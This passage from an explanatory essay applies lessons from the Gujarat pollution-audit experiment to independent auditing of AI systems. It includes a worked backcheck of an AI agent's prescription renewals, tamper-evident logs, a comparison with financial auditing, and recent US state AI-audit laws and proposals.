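Across all pollutants, the new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more violations at the plants under the new rules. The reduction therefore did not come simply from the experiment attracting more honest auditors.

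About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30.

Nearly all of this improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit did not clearly rise. Honest reports mainly changed the behaviour of these plants because they risked the harshest penalties. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was only slightly too high.

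The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extreme readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, it fell to 0.11, though they give reasons to think the extreme readings were real. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

### Whether the result carries over to AI

Every plant under the new rules was subject to all of the changes at once, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the researchers began to pay for accuracy. This suggests that the payments helped, but something else could have changed at the same time.

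The parts also probably depend on one another. If auditors were paid more but nobody checked their work, they could continue to invent readings. If colleges checked the work but factories still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would attract customers. A regulator that copied only the cheapest part might get little benefit.

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries. AI differs from pollution in several ways, most importantly in what happens after an honest report. Gujarat had legal limits and a regulator that had cut off utilities at about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment. New York's hiring law sets no minimum impact ratio and has hardly been enforced. If auditors there were more honest, job seekers would have better information, but employers might not change their tools.

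Random assignment also needs several auditors who can do the work. Gujarat had at least 34 participating audit firms each year. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditors in New York, and far fewer organisations could examine the most capable AI models.

AI is easier to check in one way, because a system's past decisions stay in the log and a second person can judge exactly the same case. The colleges in Gujarat had to measure different smoke from what the auditor had measured, and emissions vary from day to day. But two experts may disagree about whether an AI system's answer was right, whereas a laboratory can measure sulphur dioxide with an agreed method.

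### A backcheck for an AI system

Suppose the clinic that uses an AI agent to renew prescriptions has its own staff grade 3,000 logged renewals. It reports that 60 of them (2%) were wrong. But the staff also marked 30 wrong renewals as correct, so the true error rate is 3%.

An outside pharmacist now regrades 300 of the 3,000, chosen at random. Each misreported renewal has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample, so

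chance of catching at least one ≈ 1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

At five minutes per case, the regrading would take 25 hours. If only ten cases were misreported, the chance of catching at least one would fall to 65%, and with three it would be 27%. The pharmacist would often miss all three, but they would change the error rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

As with the retailer's sample, the size of the log hardly matters. If the clinic had misreported 300 of 30,000 renewals, regrading a random sample of 300 would still have a 95% chance of catching at least one misreported renewal.

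If the clinic had misreported 30 cases, the pharmacist would expect to find three of them. That would suggest that about 1% of all the clinic's renewals were misreported (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 2.9%), so the agent's true error rate could be anywhere from 2.3% to 4.9%. The backcheck is much better at showing that the clinic's figure is wrong than at estimating the correct one.

Competent pharmacists sometimes disagree, so three disagreements don't prove that the clinic was dishonest. A second outside pharmacist could grade the same 300 cases. If the two outsiders nearly always agree with each other but not with the clinic, the clinic's grading is probably at fault.

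Several features of the Gujarat system would make this check stronger:

- The clinic submits its grades before anyone draws the sample, so it can't correct only the cases that the pharmacist will see.
- The pharmacist doesn't see the clinic's grades.
- A regulator, or a group of clinics, assigns the pharmacist and pays from a common fund.
- Another expert regrades some of the pharmacist's cases, and the pharmacist's pay depends partly on the result.

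A regulator could save money by checking one clinic in five each year. A clinic that misreported 30 cases would then have about a 19% chance of being caught in any year, so the penalty needed to deter it would be five times as high as if the regulator checked every clinic.

### Records missing from the log

If the clinic deletes the 30 wrong renewals before the pharmacist draws the sample for the backcheck, the pharmacist can't find them even by regrading every remaining case.

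A tamper-evident log makes such deletions visible. For every new entry, the software computes a hash, or short fingerprint, from the entry and the previous hash. If someone changes or removes entry 500, its hash and all the later ones no longer match. The clinic could still recompute the whole chain, so it should also send the latest hash to an outsider every evening. Any later change to that day's entries would then produce a hash that differs from the outsider's copy.

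A matching hash shows that nobody altered the record after the clinic sent the hash, but not that the record was complete or true to begin with. The hashes would still match if the clinic ran some renewals through a second copy of the agent that keeps no log, or if it entered false information in the record.

To test whether the log is complete, an auditor needs a record that the clinic doesn't control. One such record is the developer's billing, if the developer charges for each renewal. If it billed for 3,030 renewals and the log shows 3,000, the clinic has to explain the difference. The auditor could also pick 300 prescriptions from pharmacies' records and look for each one in the clinic's log. If 30 renewals were missing from the log, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

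### How companies report their finances

Financial auditors pick entries in a company's accounts and look for the invoices that support them, which tests whether the entries are real. They also start with invoices and look for the matching entries, which tests whether the accounts are complete.

The division of work between a company and its auditor could also suit AI. In the United States, the management of a public company prepares the accounts, and its chief executive and finance chief sign a statement about them. An outside auditor then gives an opinion on whether the accounts are right in all material respects, meaning any remaining errors are too small to affect a reasonable investor's decisions. The auditor examines only samples, so the opinion isn't a guarantee.

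Under this model, the clinic would state that its agent's error rate was 2%, and the auditor would say whether that was materially correct. They would need to agree in advance on what counts as material, such as a misstatement of half a percentage point. The clinic would remain responsible for its figure after the auditor approved it. New York's hiring law is weaker on this point, because the auditor calculates the ratios and none of the employer's three main duties requires a manager to sign for them.

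| | Company accounts | New York's hiring law | Gujarat's new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the figures | The company | The auditor | The auditor |
| Who chooses the auditor | The company | The employer | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The company | The employer | A central fund |
| Who checks the auditor | An oversight board | The city, rarely | Colleges, for 20% of readings |

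The weakness of financial auditing is that companies choose and pay their own auditors. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, an energy company that had committed fraud. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* uses this case to show how much an auditor risks by approving false accounts, but that risk did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving Enron's.

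In 2002 Congress created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies. Three former heads of the US financial regulator wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but that proposal failed. Duflo and colleagues point to evidence that payment still matters in a related business, credit ratings. One study compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with an agency paid by investors. Their ratings differed more when the first agency probably had more business at stake.

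Random assignment every year would be expensive for complex audits, because a new auditor has to learn the client's books. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. An auditor who needs months to understand how a bank uses its AI agents could stay for three years, as long as the bank could not choose or dismiss the auditor.

### Proposals for third-party AI assessment

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations that verify AI. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from conducting certain audits from then on. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it expects them to add another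 set of rules while national and international standards are still developing.

Illinois requires developers of the most capable models to have an independent audit every year and sets rules for publishing the results. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license AI auditors. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill introduced in July, concerns outside verification that AI developers meet safety and transparency requirements.

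A register can exclude unqualified auditors, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest that Gujarat's old system had. California's law also covers only assessments needed to comply with state law. If no state law requires the clinic to publish its error rate, an unregistered auditor could still vouch for the 2% figure.

The American proposal closest to the Gujarat system is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). It calls for a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign auditors to AI companies, which now choose their own. But the fees would be optional, so a developer that expected a bad result could stay out. In Gujarat, a factory that refused an audit could in principle lose its water and electricity, though about 30% of the plants in the experiment submitted no report in a given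 year.

Common funding would also help small auditors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many organisations that assess AI are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies whose products they assess. Desai (2026), who runs a company that sells AI assessments, asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the AI auditors. She has an interest in the answer, but New York's experience suggests the question is a good one.

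Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares three proposals for what should happen when a model fails an assessment. A federal bill would let attorneys general ask a court to intervene. Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or deter the release of a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, while OpenAI's would give the government only an advisory role. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, wants assessors to test models directly instead of just confirming that developers follow their own procedures.

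The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties organisation, is more cautious in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). It accepts that outsiders can reduce conflicts of interest and notice risks that a company's own staff miss. But it notes that even good assessors struggle to design tests that measure what they intend, and can't easily predict how people will use a system.

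Its companion article, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that badly designed schemes could overlook the most important ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites New York City's hiring law as one that seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

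The third warning applies to deployers as well as developers. If an audit gave the clinic a legal defence, the clinic would want the easiest audit that qualified, and an injured patient could be worse off than with no audit. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by granting the defence only to clinics that had passed a backcheck.

Most of these proposals concern developers, and several focus on tests before release. Kim's assurance process also covers systems in use, which are the source of a deployer's figures. California could extend its scheme to cover systems in use before the register opens in 2029. For example, it could require registered auditors to keep the cases they grade, then have a different auditor regrade a random fifth of them and publish how often the two disagreed.
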